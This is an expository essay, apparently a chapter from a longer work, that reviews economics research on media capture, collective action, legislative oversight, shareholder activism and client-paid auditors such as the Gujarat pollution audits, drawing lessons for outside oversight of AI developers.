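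Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers had more than three quarters of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Measured corruption was also higher. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't claim that it shows cause and effect. Causation could run the other way, because a leader who has held power for decades has had time to close rival newspapers.

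A company that wants to bury a damaging test result faces the same calculation, and it can pay for silence with advertising, contracts or investment. Besley and Prat cite evidence from Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales that is consistent with companies and newspapers trading favours.

### When one person has the facts

The politician has to pay only the outlets that have proof. In one version of Besley and Prat's model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. A few good ones spend a lot and often find proof, while the rest seldom find any. If few enough outlets have proof, the politician buys them off.

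Suppose an outside evaluator is the only party beyond an AI developer's management that has seen a dangerous test result. Even if a thousand newspapers cover the company, the developer needs to silence only the evaluator. If publication is worth $2 million to the evaluator and silence is worth $30 million to the developer, both gain from any payment for silence between those figures. The developer could offer this one evaluator up to $30 million, but if fifteen outlets had the result, it would have to split that sum among them, leaving at most $2 million for each.

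Giving the same proof to more people makes it harder to keep them all quiet, as long as they don't all depend on the same source of income. Anthropic's commitment to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 staff helps for this reason, but Anthropic pays all of their salaries. Three evaluators with separate sources of income might be harder to silence than a much larger number of employees.

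Others must also be able to check the proof. Besley and Prat assume that outlets can print only verifiable facts. An engineer who has a bad feeling about a model but no documents may tell ten reporters without giving any of them a story they can publish.

### Interviews instead of cash

A government or company that can't pay for silence can offer access instead. In another version of Besley and Prat's model, the politician offers interviews to outlets that keep quiet. An interview is worth less to each outlet when more of them get one. Suppose interviews are worth $10 million in total, split equally among the outlets that get them, and a scoop is worth $2 million. With four outlets, each interview is worth $2.5 million, more than the scoop, so all four stay silent. With six, each interview is worth less than $1.7 million, so they publish.

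A large press is again harder to silence. But Besley and Prat assume that the politician loses nothing by giving the interviews, so she will offer them even to hide something minor. Reporters who cover an AI developer know without being threatened that one hostile story could lose them early access to its models or a call back before a deadline.

A quiet press is hard to interpret. Besley and Prat note that a country without scandals may have very independent media, which frighten politicians into behaving well, or very obedient media. Likewise, a company that gets no bad press may be behaving well because it is closely watched, or its monitors may be keeping quiet.

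More outlets may not make news coverage more accurate, either. Besley and Prat discuss other models in which bias comes from readers who like to have their beliefs confirmed, or from reporters' own politics, and adding independent outlets can increase it. A large press may be hard to bribe and still tell different audiences what they want to hear.

### Small stakes and short attention

Outsiders who are entitled to complain may still do nothing. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that free riding often keeps large groups from acting in their common interest when each member has little at stake. Suppose a weak product rule costs ten million people $5 each and saves five companies $6 million each. The public loses $50 million and the companies gain only $30 million, but the companies will probably win. Each company can justify hiring a lobbyist, but an afternoon spent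 on the subject is worth more to a citizen than the $5 he stands to lose.

Olson argued that large groups manage to organise by offering their members something that other people can't have. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors a journal and help with malpractice suits, and used some of their support to lobby. A campaign for safer AI has no obvious equivalent, because people who never contributed would enjoy the safety too. Olson's theory explains less well why many people give to causes that bring them no personal benefit. Their donations can pay a few specialists to read technical reports, so the donors don't have to read them.

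Official procedures can make the imbalance worse. In *Abdication or Delegation*, McCubbins describes how early rules required the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to contract with outside groups to write its regulations. The commission couldn't cover the cost, so only groups prepared to pay for the work themselves took part. McCubbins adds that politicians risk little when scattered groups stay away from such proceedings, because those groups are also less likely to influence elections.

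Publishing a warning doesn't ensure that people notice it. A warning on page 90 of a safety report is public, but hardly anyone may know about it. Besley and Prat's main model leaves this problem out by assuming that one report in one outlet is enough to inform every voter. According to the blog post *Fire alarms, Gasland, and how we think* (2011), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that government policy tends to move in small steps for years and then jump after an event such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If AI policy follows this pattern, a published warning may have little effect until something has gone wrong.

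### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures have a version of the same problem, because they cannot watch every agency that carries out their laws. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways to supervise agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect an agency's work for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. With a "fire alarm", they wait for people the agency has hurt to complain, and then act.

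McCubbins explains why politicians prefer alarms to patrols. With alarms, they spend less time searching, hear about problems voters care about, and can take credit for fixing them. A patrol may take weeks to find something that interests no voter. Legislators can also make alarms easier to raise. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce in advance what they are considering, invite comments and respond to the evidence they receive. This gives anyone who follows the process time to call a legislator before the agency decides.

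Congress seems to have taken this preference a long way. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* argues that Congress has largely given up routine, forward-looking patrols as its parties have polarised, and proposes an office to warn it of problems early. However, the exploratory study *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) uses a broader definition of oversight and finds that Congress supervises the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

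A complaint doesn't guarantee a response. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers know much less about when individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let people complain. A complaint may also mislead, because the people who make it have a stake in the outcome. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, lists this among the problems with relying on complainants. A rival company that reports an unsafe AI model may be right, but it would also like the model withdrawn.

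### Harms that come without warning

An alarm is most useful when a harm starts small and the people who suffer it can tell where it came from. If a customer-service chatbot gives wrong advice about refunds, customers notice within days and complain, and the company or a regulator can fix the problem before most users have lost anything.

With other harms, people have much less chance to complain in time. Someone who breathed asbestos at work might feel well for thirty years. A person who uses an AI model to help design a biological weapon has no reason to complain about its answers, and his intended victims don't know about him. A model used only inside its developer has no customers to complain. In such cases the first complaint may come from the victims of a disaster, so somebody has to look for the danger beforehand.

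Sometimes people inside an organisation have evidence of misconduct but nobody acts on it. In July 2019 the news organisation ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. According to *Keeping tabs on the executive*, the agency had by then known of misconduct in the group for years.

Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, study how political control becomes lopsided when outsiders notice some mistakes more easily than others. For example, if a regulator approves a dangerous medicine, patients and their families complain, but if it delays a good one, most of the people the medicine could have saved never learn that it existed. A regulator that answers mainly to complaints will therefore be too cautious.

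With AI models, the imbalance could be reversed. Users who lose a popular model notice at once and can say what they miss, but people protected by a safeguard may never know that anyone planned to attack them. A legislature that waited for complaints could hear many about the safeguard and none about the attacks it prevented. After a single large attack, people would complain about the missing safeguard instead, but the harm would already have happened.

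Patrols have gaps as well. An inspector who tests a model for help with chemical weapons may learn nothing about whether it can deceive its users. Routine inspection also has to continue through years when it finds nothing, which is when its budget is easiest to cut.

### Combining an insider with outsiders

Insiders and outsiders tend to miss problems for different reasons, so using both can catch more than using either alone. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A problem counts as caught only if somebody makes it known outside the company.

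Suppose an insider with close access finds 80% of a developer's serious problems but, because of the pressures described above, reports only half of them, or 40% of the total. Ten outsiders each find just 3% but publish everything they find. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss a given problem is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so together they publish about 26% of the problems.

The insider fails to report a problem 60% of the time, and all the outsiders miss it 74% of the time. If these failures are independent, both happen about 44% of the time (0.6 × 0.74). Together, the insider and outsiders therefore catch about 56% of problems, compared with 40% for the insider alone.

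Ten newspapers that rely on the same leaked document are not ten independent monitors. If the outsiders share sources, each still finds 3%, but they find the same things:

| Sources used by the ten outsiders | Caught by outsiders alone | Caught with the insider |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten separate sources | 26% | 56% |
| Five sources, each shared by two outsiders | 14% | 48% |
| One source shared by all ten | 3% | 42% |

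How much the outsiders add also depends on how much their findings overlap with the insider's. The total would stay at 40% if their separate findings were all problems that he had already reported, and would rise to 66% if they were all problems that he had missed or kept quiet about. A journalist with a source in the engineering team may therefore add more than several journalists who carefully read the evaluator's published report.

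Doubling the number of independent outsiders to twenty would raise the original total from 56% to about 67%. Persuading the insider to report three quarters of what he finds would raise it to about 70%. Which is easier depends on whether twenty separate sources exist.

The overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose half the problems are invisible from outside, and each outsider finds 6% of the other half, which is still 3% of the total. The share of problems that the insider and outsiders catch together falls only slightly, to 54%, but they now catch about 68% of the visible problems and only 40% of the hidden ones. If the most dangerous problems concern models that the developer uses internally, adding outsiders without access does not help find them.

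Outsiders can also affect how honest the insider is. Suppose again that silence about a problem would save the developer $30 million and the insider would normally accept $2 million. If ten independent outsiders have a 26% chance of exposing the problem anyway, his silence is worth only about $22 million to the developer. He also risks his reputation, because exposure may reveal that he knew. If that would cost him $10 million in future work, he will want about $4.6 million to keep quiet, which the developer can still easily afford. For the bargain to fail, exposure would have to cost him about $77 million, or the outsiders would have to be much better at finding what he hides.

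## Studies and surveys of activist investors

Economic models predict that a shareholder with a big enough stake will pay to correct bad management. Researchers can test this prediction on thousands of campaigns by activist hedge funds, which may press a company to sell a division, pay out more cash or replace its chief executive. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares and wants to influence it must file a public notice, Schedule 13D, so researchers know when most campaigns began.

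### The jump in the share price

An event study measures how a share price moves around a piece of news. Suppose a target's shares rise 8% in the weeks around the filing, while shares in similar companies rise 1%. The abnormal return is the difference, 7 percentage points. Any one company may have had other news in those weeks, so researchers average the results for hundreds of targets, and the effects of unrelated news mostly cancel out.

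*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) examines campaigns by hedge funds in the United States between 2001 and 2006. The average abnormal return was about 7% and did not reverse over the following year. The funds got at least part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases. They seldom tried to take control, and most campaigns were not confrontational.

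The jump reflects what traders expect. They may think the managers will do better, or that another company will buy the target at a high price. They may also believe the fund is good at spotting cheap shares, in which case the price would rise even if the fund never spoke to the company.

A quick gain could also hurt a company in later years. Martin Lipton, a lawyer whose firm advises companies facing activists, argued that fear of these funds leads companies to cut investment and research to raise current earnings. He challenged the funds' defenders to examine how targets fared more than 24 months after a campaign.

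### Following the targets for years

In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) collected 2,040 filings from 1994 to 2007 and followed each target company for up to five years. Their main measure was Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its capital. A company with a market value of $1.5 billion and $1 billion of capital on its books has a Q of 1.5. The targets' average Q was higher three, four and five years after the campaign began than in the year it started.

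Share prices did not fall later either, even in the three years after a fund cut its stake below 5%. The same was true of hostile campaigns and of campaigns that pushed companies to invest less or borrow more. Bebchuk and his co-authors concluded that the data did not support Lipton's warning.

But activists don't choose their targets at random. Bebchuk and colleagues found that they tend to arrive when a company is doing worse than its competitors, and such a company might have recovered without them. Similarly, a football club usually sacks its manager after a run of defeats, and results often improve under the new one, partly because very bad runs seldom last. Crediting an activist with a recovery that would have happened anyway is an error called selection bias.

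The usual remedy is to compare each target with a similar company that no activist approached, so the result depends on which companies count as similar. The figures in the invented example below are yearly profits as a percentage of assets.

| Company | Two years before | One year before | Year of campaign | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target | 12% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Match with the same profit in the campaign year | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
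| Match with the same profit and the same decline | 12% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The target seems to have gained two percentage points from the campaign when compared with the steady company, but nothing when compared with the company that had also been declining.

deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found this pattern in real data. They studied 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011. When they matched companies on the level of profits alone, the targets appeared to improve. When they matched on the recent trend as well, the improvement disappeared. Bebchuk and colleagues had controlled for the level of past performance.

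deHaan and colleagues also objected to counting every campaign equally. Suppose a company worth $20 million gains 30% and a company worth $20 billion loses 1%. The average return is a healthy 14.5%, but the shareholders together are $194 million poorer. In their sample, the average target beat comparable shares by 5.9% over two years, and the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, produced most of that gain. The other four-fifths ended 1.6% behind, a difference that could easily be chance. The leading AI developers are thousands of times larger than the companies that did well.

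Martijn Cremers, Erasmo Giambona, Simone Sepe and Eric Wang reached a more negative conclusion. They matched each target in an extended version of Bebchuk's data with similar companies. The targets' value rose, but by less than that of the matched companies, and the gap was larger for targets that invested heavily in research. *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation* (Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, 2017) summarises that study and also reports its own tests, in which targets' risk of bankruptcy was about 10% higher than that of matched companies in the first three years.

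Matching controls only for differences that a database records. A fund might choose a company because its managers are unusually stubborn, and such a company could lag behind its match even without an activist. The study by Cremers and his co-authors therefore doesn't prove that activists destroy value, just as a rising Q doesn't prove that they create it. Fear of activists may also have improved the matched companies, in which case the comparison understates what activism achieves.

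Research using factory-level data is more favourable to activists. Brav, Jiang and Kim, in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, used US census records of individual factories and found that a typical target produced more efficiently within two years. They argue that standard company accounts understate the gains, partly because a parent company's accounts leave out factories it has sold. A review by Brav, Jiang and Li concludes that activism improves targets on average, but Brav and Jiang wrote many of the studies it covers, so its conclusion is hardly independent. But Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, explicitly accounted for how funds choose their targets and found no improvement in operating performance. Targets paid more to shareholders, invested less and employed fewer people.

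Much of the disagreement is about what should count as success. In deHaan's sample, other companies bought 19% of the targets, and the shareholders of those targets earned an abnormal return of 26.4% over two years, weighted by company size. Shareholders of targets that remained independent earned roughly no abnormal return. Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani (2017), in *Activism mergers*, also conclude that activists create value mainly by bringing about takeovers, although they find that targets improved after failed bids too. An activist who gets a company sold may make its shareholders richer without increasing oversight of its managers.

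The early jump in the share price is well established, but lasting gains or losses for shareholders of large companies are not. Although Bebchuk and deHaan disagree about the benefits, neither found that activists harm shareholders in the long run.

### Activist hedge funds and toxic emissions

Tobin's Q would not fall if a factory poisoned a river, unless investors expected the company to pay for it, so researchers need other data to measure external harm. US factories above a certain size in many industries must report to the Environmental Protection Agency how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and ground. The companies supply the figures, but they can be penalized for false reports and not for high ones. When the agency audited the figures, they were within 3% of its own estimates for most industries.

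Akey and Appel (2020), in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, linked these reports to 218 hedge fund campaigns at companies with 1,333 plants. After a campaign, emissions of a typical chemical at the targeted companies' plants fell by about 17% compared with other plants. Emissions of chemicals that cause cancer and other chronic diseases fell by 24%, and the plants were less likely to be cited for breaking federal pollution laws.

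The funds do not seem to have made the factories install cleaner equipment, since Akey and Appel found no increase in measures to reduce pollution. Output fell by about 10%, and emissions per unit of output fell by about 8%, though the second estimate is less certain. Together these changes are enough to explain the whole decline in emissions (0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83), so the neighbours benefited because the activists wanted a leaner business.

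Owners apparently profited too, because these targets' share prices jumped as usual. But the selection problem applies again, since a struggling company might have cut production without an activist. Customers may also have bought the missing goods from another factory, which would move some of the pollution there.

According to Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green*, Yongqiang Chu and Daxuan Zhao found that companies targeted by activists invested more in green technology and cut toxic emissions by more than 40% across the company, but by only 20% at individual plants. The gap suggests that companies closed or sold their dirtiest plants. Closing a plant helps the people who live near it, but a plant that is sold may keep polluting under its new owner.

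The hedge fund evidence weakens the claim that whatever enriches shareholders must hurt everyone else, but it is much less informative about harms that are profitable to continue.

### Investors who asked for less pollution

In November 2014 New York City's pension funds, which owned shares in more than 3,000 US companies, began the Boardroom Accountability Project, a campaign asking companies to let long-term shareholders nominate directors. The funds chose companies for their climate risk, lack of board diversity or excessive chief executive pay. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) studied the companies chosen for climate risk, which accounted for 62 of the 181 demands in its sample.

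The funds had picked these companies largely from a list of the owners of the biggest coal, oil and gas reserves. Knowing how the targets were chosen made it easier to find suitable comparisons than in most studies of activism. The researchers matched each target with a company in the same industry that had similar finances and a similar environmental record, and compared the two from three years before the campaign to three years after.

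Toxic releases at the targets' plants fell 15% relative to the plants' sales. Air monitors within two miles also recorded less pollution harmful to health. Production did not fall. The companies changed their processes, took more steps to prevent leaks, and spent more on pollution controls at the power plants for which figures exist.

Owners paid for the cleanup. The targets' profitability fell by 3.3 percentage points relative to their matches, a large drop given that the matched companies had averaged 5.1% before the campaign. The targets' share prices also fell by an estimated 0.5% relative to the market after investors learned of the proposals. These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper. In an earlier version, Naaraayanan and colleagues reported that the cleanup did not reduce financial performance or returns.

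Companies that the same campaign approached about pay or diversity made changes in those areas but did not reduce their pollution. General attention from a powerful investor was evidently not enough to reduce pollution unless the investor asked about the environment. The campaign was about climate, but the study's main measure is toxic chemicals, which are a different harm. The study also doesn't put a value on the health benefits, so it can't be used to judge whether they were worth what the owners lost.

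The companies had good reason to take the request seriously. New York was working with California's two largest public pension funds, and together the three managed more than $650 billion. They wrote to other shareholders to ask for support and attended the annual meetings. Companies eventually adopted nearly 90% of the campaign's proposals, many without waiting for a vote.

The pension funds, which had holdings spread across the market, reduced pollution on purpose, while the hedge funds, which had larger stakes in single companies, reduced it as a by-product. Economic theory gives a reason to expect this, since an owner with a bigger stake bears more of the cost of a safeguard. But the funds also differed in other ways. Elected trustees help run New York's pension funds, and the people whose savings they manage may want clean air as well as a pension. Edmans warns that research can miss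 such differences when it treats all large shareholders as one kind of investor.

Another set of engagements seems not to have cost shareholders any money. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large institutional investor that talked privately to 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor made 2,152 series of requests about environmental, social or governance matters, and companies did what it asked in 18% of them. The success rate was 24% for governance requests and 13% for environmental and social ones. Successful series took nearly a year and a half on average.

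Shares in the companies that agreed had an abnormal return of 7.1% in the year after the investor first approached them, while shares in the companies that refused showed no reaction. The difference does not show that doing good generally raises returns, because companies probably agree most readily to changes that are cheap or profitable. Karakaş also reports that companies with more capacity to change were more likely to agree, so a well-run company might have agreed and had a good year for the same underlying reason. The study counts a request as successful when the company acts on it, which is a weaker test than measuring how much pollution reached the neighbours.

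Investors may influence companies without asking them to change. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) find that companies reduce their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds own more of their shares, but find no rise in shareholder proposals or in votes against directors. Managers may be trying to give their owners what they want, or the funds may have talked to them privately, which would not appear in records of proposals and votes. If the effect is real, a pension fund that sells its oil shares in protest may raise the company's emissions by leaving it with owners who care less about the environment.

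### Why most large holders do little

The largest shareholders of most big American companies are index fund managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, roughly in proportion to each company's size, and competes mainly by charging low fees. The fund can't sell its shares in a badly run company that stays on the list, so one might expect its managers to work hard at improving the company.

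Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers have little reason to oversee the companies they invest in. Suppose a manager's funds hold 8% of a company worth $100 billion, and better oversight would raise the company's value by 1%. The funds' investors would gain $80 million, but a manager charging them 0.05% a year would collect only an extra $40,000 a year. The manager would not win customers from its rivals, because other funds that follow the same index would gain just as much.

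Bebchuk and Hirst counted 45 people working on stewardship (monitoring companies, talking to them and voting) at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street. Each firm held shares in thousands of companies. At an assumed $300,000 a person, the three together spent about $23 million a year on stewardship, less than 0.2% of the fees they earned from managing shares.

Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen reached a more hopeful estimate in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (2022). They calculated that the average institution earns an extra $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rises by 1%. This includes fees on the new money clients tend to move into funds that have done well. The figure ranges from about $20,000 for holdings in small companies to about $308,000 for large ones.

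The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Under Bebchuk and Hirst's salary assumption, $129,000 pays for less than half of one employee. That is enough for someone to read the arguments before an important vote, especially if the extra fees continue for several years, but it would be a poor return on a full activist campaign. The prospect of new customers should also matter more to a fund manager who picks shares than to one who follows an index.

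Both calculations assume that monitoring makes the shares more valuable, so neither gives a manager a reason to support a safeguard that lowers the share price.

### What investors say they do

In *Behind the Scenes*, McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2015) surveyed 143 institutional investors, many of them very large, to learn about the private conversations that public records miss. In the previous five years, 63% had held direct discussions with a company's management, and 45% had spoken to a board without the managers present. Long-term investors intervened more than short-term ones.

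Many had also sold shares in protest, 49% because of poor performance and 39% because of poor governance. They usually tried talking first. Some 42% believed that the threat of selling disciplines managers, though this figure measures investors' beliefs and not managers' behaviour. Respondents said the main obstacles to intervening included free riding and laws that restrict investors from acting together. An investor who organises others to overcome free riding can therefore run into legal trouble.

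These figures probably overstate how active investors are. Only about 4% of those invited took part, and some investors received the questionnaire at corporate governance conferences, which attract people who care about the subject. Still, the survey shows that a shareholder who never appears in the news may be talking to the board.

Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2024), in *Sustainable Investing in Practice*, asked 509 fund managers whether they would give up money to prevent harm, a question the survey above did not ask. The managers responded between November 2023 and February 2024, and 219 of them ran funds marketed as sustainable. Only 27% of all the managers would let a company sacrifice even one basis point of yearly return, or $10 a year on a $100,000 investment, for better environmental or social performance. Among managers of sustainable funds, the figure was 30%.

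Many investors explained that they have a legal duty to put their clients' financial interests first. Yet 76% had pressed companies to improve their environmental or social performance, mainly because they expected this to make their shares more valuable. Those who had never done so mainly cited their small stakes and the cost. In shareholder votes, 78% had supported proposals they thought would leave a company's value unchanged, but only 27% had supported one they expected to lower it even slightly.

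The managers' answers also weaken the theory that investors with many holdings will restrain one company to protect the others. The managers ranked the effect on their other holdings last among their reasons for how they vote on social and environmental proposals.

Like the shareholders Hart and Zingales imagined, many savers may be willing to give up some profit to benefit others, but most of the fund managers who vote on their behalf are not. Clients can change this by choosing a fund with stricter rules. About 72% of the managers in the survey said that fund rules, company policies, clients' wishes or concern for their reputation had led them to invest, vote or engage differently. However, many of those rules bar managers from holding certain shares, and a manager who cannot hold a polluter's shares cannot vote at its annual meeting.

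### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In December 2020 a newly founded hedge fund called Engine No. 1 proposed four new directors for the oil company ExxonMobil. The fund owned about 0.02% of the shares, worth roughly $40 million. ExxonMobil was about to report a loss of $22 billion for the year. The fund argued that the company had invested badly and was unprepared for a world that might use less oil.

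The simple model of a large shareholder cannot explain this campaign. With a stake of $40 million, Engine No. 1 would have had to raise the share price by about 26% to earn back even $10.5 million, Gantchev's estimate of the average cost of a campaign. But defeating one of the world's most famous companies was also good advertising for the firm, which launched an index fund for ordinary investors less than a month after the vote.

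BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of ExxonMobil's shares. At the annual meeting in May 2021, BlackRock voted for three of the four nominees, and Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. Three of the nominees won seats.

Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon had described this division of labour in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013). In their account, big institutions seldom start a campaign, because each would bear the cost but share the gain with its competitors. They are willing to judge others' proposals, so activists find the problem and propose a remedy, and the institutions decide whether it goes ahead. As Cremers and colleagues put it, the activists specialise in monitoring and the institutions in cheap diversification.

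Activist investors need other shareholders' votes, which keeps them in check. A fund that wants to strip a company's assets and sell its shares has to persuade investors who expect to hold theirs for decades. Because the outcome depends on votes, an activist with a tiny stake can also win if its case is good.

But the same check limits what an activist can usefully propose. If most fund managers refuse to give up even a hundredth of a percent a year, an activist who wants to reduce harm has to promise them a profit, or at least no loss. Engine No. 1 did so by presenting climate change as a threat to ExxonMobil's own earnings. An activist would have a much harder time after saying openly that a safeguard would cost shareholders money and protect strangers, although New York's pension funds show that such a cleanup is possible.

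The activist also has to know there is a problem. Engine No. 1 could build much of its case from ExxonMobil's published accounts and spending plans, and the institutions could check it against the same documents. A shareholder with 0.02% of an AI developer would have no comparable way to discover a dangerous test result that the company had not disclosed.

ExxonMobil's record after the vote is mixed. In January 2022 it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. In 2023 it agreed to buy Denbury, which owned carbon dioxide pipelines, for $4.9 billion, and then the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. In early 2024 it sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off the ballot. Its shares had risen sharply by then, but oil prices had too, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine.

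Chevron, the other American oil giant, faced no such contest for board seats, so it can serve as a rough comparison. It announced a similar net zero aim for its oil and gas production three months before ExxonMobil did, and it agreed to buy the oil producer Hess for $53 billion in the same month that ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer. Comparing two companies can't settle whether the three new directors changed ExxonMobil's course, but this comparison gives little sign that they did.

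## Experiments and records on auditors paid by those they check

The investors who weighed Engine No. 1's case could trust ExxonMobil's accounts partly because an outside firm had audited them. ExxonMobil paid that firm, as companies almost everywhere pay their auditors. The theory of collusion predicts that a monitor paid by the company it checks will be lenient, but not how lenient. To measure the leniency, researchers need to know what an honest auditor would have reported, and there is usually no record of that.

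### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered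 the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed them up, and lost.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they put a randomly chosen half of the plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. A central fund paid every auditor the same 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit and a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000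 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. The table covers dust and soot from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. It gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---:|---:|
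| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the re-checks did not. Both would have bunched if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the dust limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than measuring.

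The pattern held for other pollutants. At plants under the old system, about 56% of all re-checked readings met the legal limits, but auditors reported that almost 85% did. One mismatch proves little because pollution varies from day to day, but honest errors would not nearly all favour the client. The new rules cut the gap between the two rates from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of untreated wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The improvement was mainly in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from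 chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

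### Which part of the package worked

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and argue that some would have little effect alone. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can still invent the figures. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor may weigh the risk of being caught in a re-check against the business that a reputation for leniency brings in.

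The accuracy bonus came a year later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They had also shown the auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, which alone might have made some auditors more careful.

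The design is much better at separating the effect of who the auditors were from the effect of the terms they worked under. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain that difference. The extra income can't explain it by itself either, since a firm could have spent it on better work for all its clients.

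An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the accountants who check municipal budgets. Until 2012 the mayor effectively chose them. The national government then introduced a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its current auditor's three-year term ended. National rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. Because the terms ended at different times for reasons unrelated to the reform, Vannutelli could compare municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting for one.

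Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to 1% or less afterward. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this mostly by collecting property tax that some owners had been avoiding, without cutting spending or raising tax rates. Italian municipalities cannot default, so national taxpayers ultimately cover their debts. A lenient auditor therefore benefited the mayor and the tax avoiders at the expense of people elsewhere.

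The draw ended auditors' hope of reappointment, which 57% had previously achieved, but it also brought in thousands of newcomers, who could have contributed to the effects. Vannutelli found sizeable effects in larger municipalities too, where the law required experienced auditors, so new people were not the whole explanation. The effects were stronger where the previous auditor had still been eligible for a second term, which suggests that the wish to be rehired had made auditors lenient.

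In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and a fixed fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. (The experimenters belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie helped fund them.) In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave audit fees to separate guidelines. That is a large gap, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Such reforms can also be undone, as in 2019, when Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

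### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The rating agency Moody's began charging issuers, the borrowers that sell the bonds, in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For those four years, the two agencies often rated the same bond but were paid by different parties.

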